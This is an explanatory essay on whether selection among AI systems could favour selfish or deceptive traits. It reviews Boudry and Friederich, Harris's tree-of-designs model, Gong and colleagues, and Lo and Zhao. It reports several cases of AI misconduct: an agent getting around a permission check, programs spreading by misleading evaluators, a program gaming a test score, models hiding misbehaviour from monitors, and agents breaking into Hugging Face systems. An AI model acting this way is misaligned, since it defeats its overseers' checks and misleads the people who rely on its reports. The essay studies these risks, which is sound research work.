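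Boudry and Friederich use a test from biology, by which animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for resources would be very dangerous.

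Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But these systems would have the traits their makers wanted, rather than an unintended general drive for power.

Boudry and Friederich think that market competition can also work like breeding. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Nuclear power has become safer too. They acknowledge that AI has far more varied uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. But breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA, although some of their crops unexpectedly turned out poisonous.

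The comparison with breeding is most reassuring about traits that people can see. A dog's aggression shows when it bites, and a plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI system that behaves well only during tests may look exactly like one that always behaves well. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this limit to breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

They reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. But they assume that deception is planned. A trait that misleads evaluators could also spread just because systems that have it get better marks.

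The two philosophers began with different views of AI risk. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) reports that the work left Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI and made Boudry take the possibility more seriously. Another article by Boudry on the subject, published in 2026 and cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), describes AI in its title as "domesticated, not feral" and "not yet" a Darwinian threat.

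### A tree of designs

Harris has a mathematical theory of what selection would do to AI systems that design their own successors. Standard models of evolution assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris instead uses a tree of possible programs. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and the branches never lead back to an earlier program.

A program's code determines how likely it is to produce each possible successor. People decide how much computing power to give those successors, and that amount is the program's fitness. They might base their decision on test scores or their own impressions. So the theory describes something closer to breeding than to natural selection, although the breeders don't control which variants appear.

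A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to the future of its line. Suppose a program runs on 100 computers and designs two successors, A and B. People give each successor 50 computers. A performs very well, so people triple the number of computers for the next generation of its line. But A is a bad designer, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, so its line then stays the same size. B has a fitness of only 1, but its descendants all have a fitness of 2, so its line then doubles every generation.

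| Generation | Computers running A's line | Computers running B's line | B's share | Mean fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 150 | 200 | 57% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 150 | 400 | 73% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 150 | 800 | 84% | 1.84 |

B's line eventually takes over, although A did three times as well at first. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a program's line grows per generation over the very long run. The average is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the factors and taking a root. A's line grows by factors of 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on, so its average falls from about 1.20 over six generations to about 1.01 over 100, and toward 1 after that. A's exponent is therefore 1, while B's is 2. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how their descendants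 perform, which is an attempt to estimate something similar.

Mean fitness fell from 2 to 1.25 after the first generation, even though people had rewarded the better program. In the Price equation, selection added 0.5 and the change from parents to successors subtracted 1.25. Fitness can also keep falling indefinitely if each program designs just one successor and every successor is worse than its parent, because there is nothing better to select.

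Harris proves that this can't happen if programs also leave exact copies of themselves. Under the condition he calls η-locking, every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable program has or comes close to.

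Suppose a tenth of A's 150 immediate successors are locked copies of A, with a fitness of 3. Every other program would have to leave locked copies too, but these would not change the outcome. The 15 copies become 45, then 135, and by the sixth generation they number 1,215, compared with 800 programs in B's line. By the tenth generation, they make up about 88 percent of the population, and the population's mean fitness is approaching 3.

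Like an archive, locked copies preserve a good program when its successors turn out worse. They require accurate copying, so error correction can help selection by preserving the best designs even if it stops random mutation, as long as other designs remain to compete with them.

The guarantee is much weaker if programs don't have to leave locked copies. Suppose each program has at least a 10 percent chance of designing a successor no worse than itself, and the highest reachable fitness is 3. Harris's theorem then guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least 0.3 per generation. At a factor of 0.3, the population would shrink by 70 percent each generation. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't prevent large numbers of very poor programs from appearing repeatedly.

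### When deception counts toward fitness

High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who judge them. He assumes programs pass on the two traits independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, the population then approaches the maximum of both traits.

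For example, suppose the most capable programs have a fitness of 6 if they are honest and 8 if they also mislead their evaluators. Each generation, the ratio of misleading programs to honest ones rises by a third. If 1 percent are misleading at the start, about 15 percent are after 10 generations and 76 percent after 20. This can happen even if no program intends to deceive anyone or represents its evaluators at all.

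This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's argument. Deception can spread gradually without prior selfishness, and designers may fail to select against it because deceptive systems look good to them. But deception doesn't amount to a drive for power or survival. A program that writes confident, flattering reports could spread this way and still accept being switched off.

The result also depends on adding the two parts together. Deception would lower fitness on average if evaluators caught misleading programs often enough and gave them nothing. In the example, a misleading program gets 8 when it succeeds and an honest one gets 6, so evaluators would have to catch deception in more than a quarter of cases. A program would also be less useful if deception used up computing time it needed for its work.

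Harris suggests giving out computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for misleading people, but as Harris acknowledges, programs could still exploit the tests. The scheduling program did this when it got a record score by handling only one of 100 transactions. So people would still need to check what a high score meant.

They might also care more about rare failures than about average fitness. Suppose 10 million programs are running, and all but one in a million have nearly the highest possible fitness. About ten then fall short, and if any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the high average offers little protection.

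Harris's model leaves out a lot. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, respond to rivals or change their designs based on how people behave. They also can't merge their code or borrow from other branches. Real developers borrow constantly, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens the comparison with natural selection, because a good idea can spread even if the system it first appeared in doesn't. For example, a company whose model loses customers can copy its rival's methods and release a better one.

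The theory shows what could follow if people give some lines of programs more computing power than others. Because it assumes this selection, it can't show that selection is inevitable. Its main results concern what happens after an unlimited number of generations, so they give little information about timing.

### Measuring what selection favours

Experiments could partly answer whether selection is making AI systems less safe. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose ways to study this but report no experiments of their own. Their main example is a coding agent that gets around a permission check to finish a task. The failure ends there if the agent keeps no record of the trick, but if it saves the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score, later versions and models trained on its work may inherit it.

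They propose measuring the effect of selection by comparing the average risk of all proposed changes with that of the accepted ones. Suppose an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions in 10 percent of tests and another that does so in 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If the system always accepts the riskier change, perhaps because it scores higher, selection has added 10 percentage points. If it accepts the riskier change 80 percent of the time, the average risk of accepted changes is 26 percent, so selection has added 6 percentage points.

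Unless developers keep and test the changes they reject, nobody can tell whether selection favoured the risky changes or whether nearly all the proposals were risky. The first problem needs a better scoring rule, and the second a better way of generating proposals.

Gong and colleagues also warn against assuming that a fault shared by several related systems must be inherited. The systems may have learned it separately from the same data or faulty test. To show inheritance, researchers would have to remove the original source and check whether the fault persists in the descendants. They would also have to compare the descendants with systems that stopped updating.

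### When selection favours helpful systems

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) question whether even natural selection would favour selfish AI. In their mathematical model, an AI system can spend resources on helping people or on copying itself. Helping slows its growth in normal times, but systems that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and people may then first restore the ones that helped them.

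Suppose a selfish line triples in each normal generation and a helpful one doubles. In every fourth generation, a failure cuts the selfish line to a tenth of its size, but people restore the helpful line completely. Over four generations, the selfish line grows by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 2.7 and the helpful line by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8. A line in which two-thirds of the systems are helpful grows slightly more than either, by a factor of about 8.9. This matches Lo and Zhao's finding that selection can favour a mixture.

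If people restored every line equally, the selfish one would grow by a factor of 27 and win easily. It could also win if it learned to repair itself without human help. Being useful to people in general isn't enough to protect a line, because competing lines also benefit from a prosperous human population. A helpful line gets its advantage from people specifically helping the systems that helped them.

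People may not keep directing their help so carefully. Checking which systems deserve it takes effort, but everyone benefits from the result, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. Punishing bad behaviour also has limits. In Lo and Zhao's model, weak penalties don't discourage selfishness, but if evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones can give systems more reason to appear helpful or evade control than to be helpful. They cite experiments in which penalising a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour.

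The model therefore weakens Hendrycks's premise about selfishness but does not show that selection among AI systems will be safe. It suggests that the outcome depends on whether people can identify helpful systems and whether those systems still need people.

### Which conditions hold now

AI systems in use already have the variation that selection requires. Developers sell competing models in many versions, and customers add their own instructions, tools and training.

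AI models also differ in how widely people copy them. A popular model runs on more machines and earns money that can pay for a successor, while companies withdraw models that few people use. Some of this success has little to do with the model itself. A company may win customers because it has more chips or a better sales team, and selection for those advantages doesn't favour any particular trait in its models.

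New AI models inherit code, data and methods from earlier ones, and developers often train one model on another's output. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model passed on a trait through text that didn't visibly express it, so developers may not always know what a new model has inherited. But developers can also use ideas from several rivals in a single model, which makes it hard to say which one it descends from.

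These three conditions are enough for selection in Lewontin's broad sense. Within a company, selection usually uses a score that people chose, as in AIDE² or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Across the market, as with public code, it is closer to natural selection, because customers, companies and governments do not share a score. They may make each choice deliberately without anyone choosing the overall result.

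AI systems don't yet meet the condition for going feral, which is to keep reproducing without human permission. They need computers, electricity and money, and people still control most of the supply. Lo and Zhao think people still have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and copied.

That influence has limits. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao cite this as an example of agents trying to understand or deceive the system that graded them. The case shows that agents can get past the boundaries people set, but breaking into a company's computers is not the same as maintaining copies there, competing for resources and passing on differences to later generations.

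Selection across the market is probably already unavoidable, unless one agency gains control over which systems everyone may copy. But the improvements don't have to come from that selection. A company can work out a better training method from theory, test it once and release a single new model. Customers' choices will then affect how far that model spreads.
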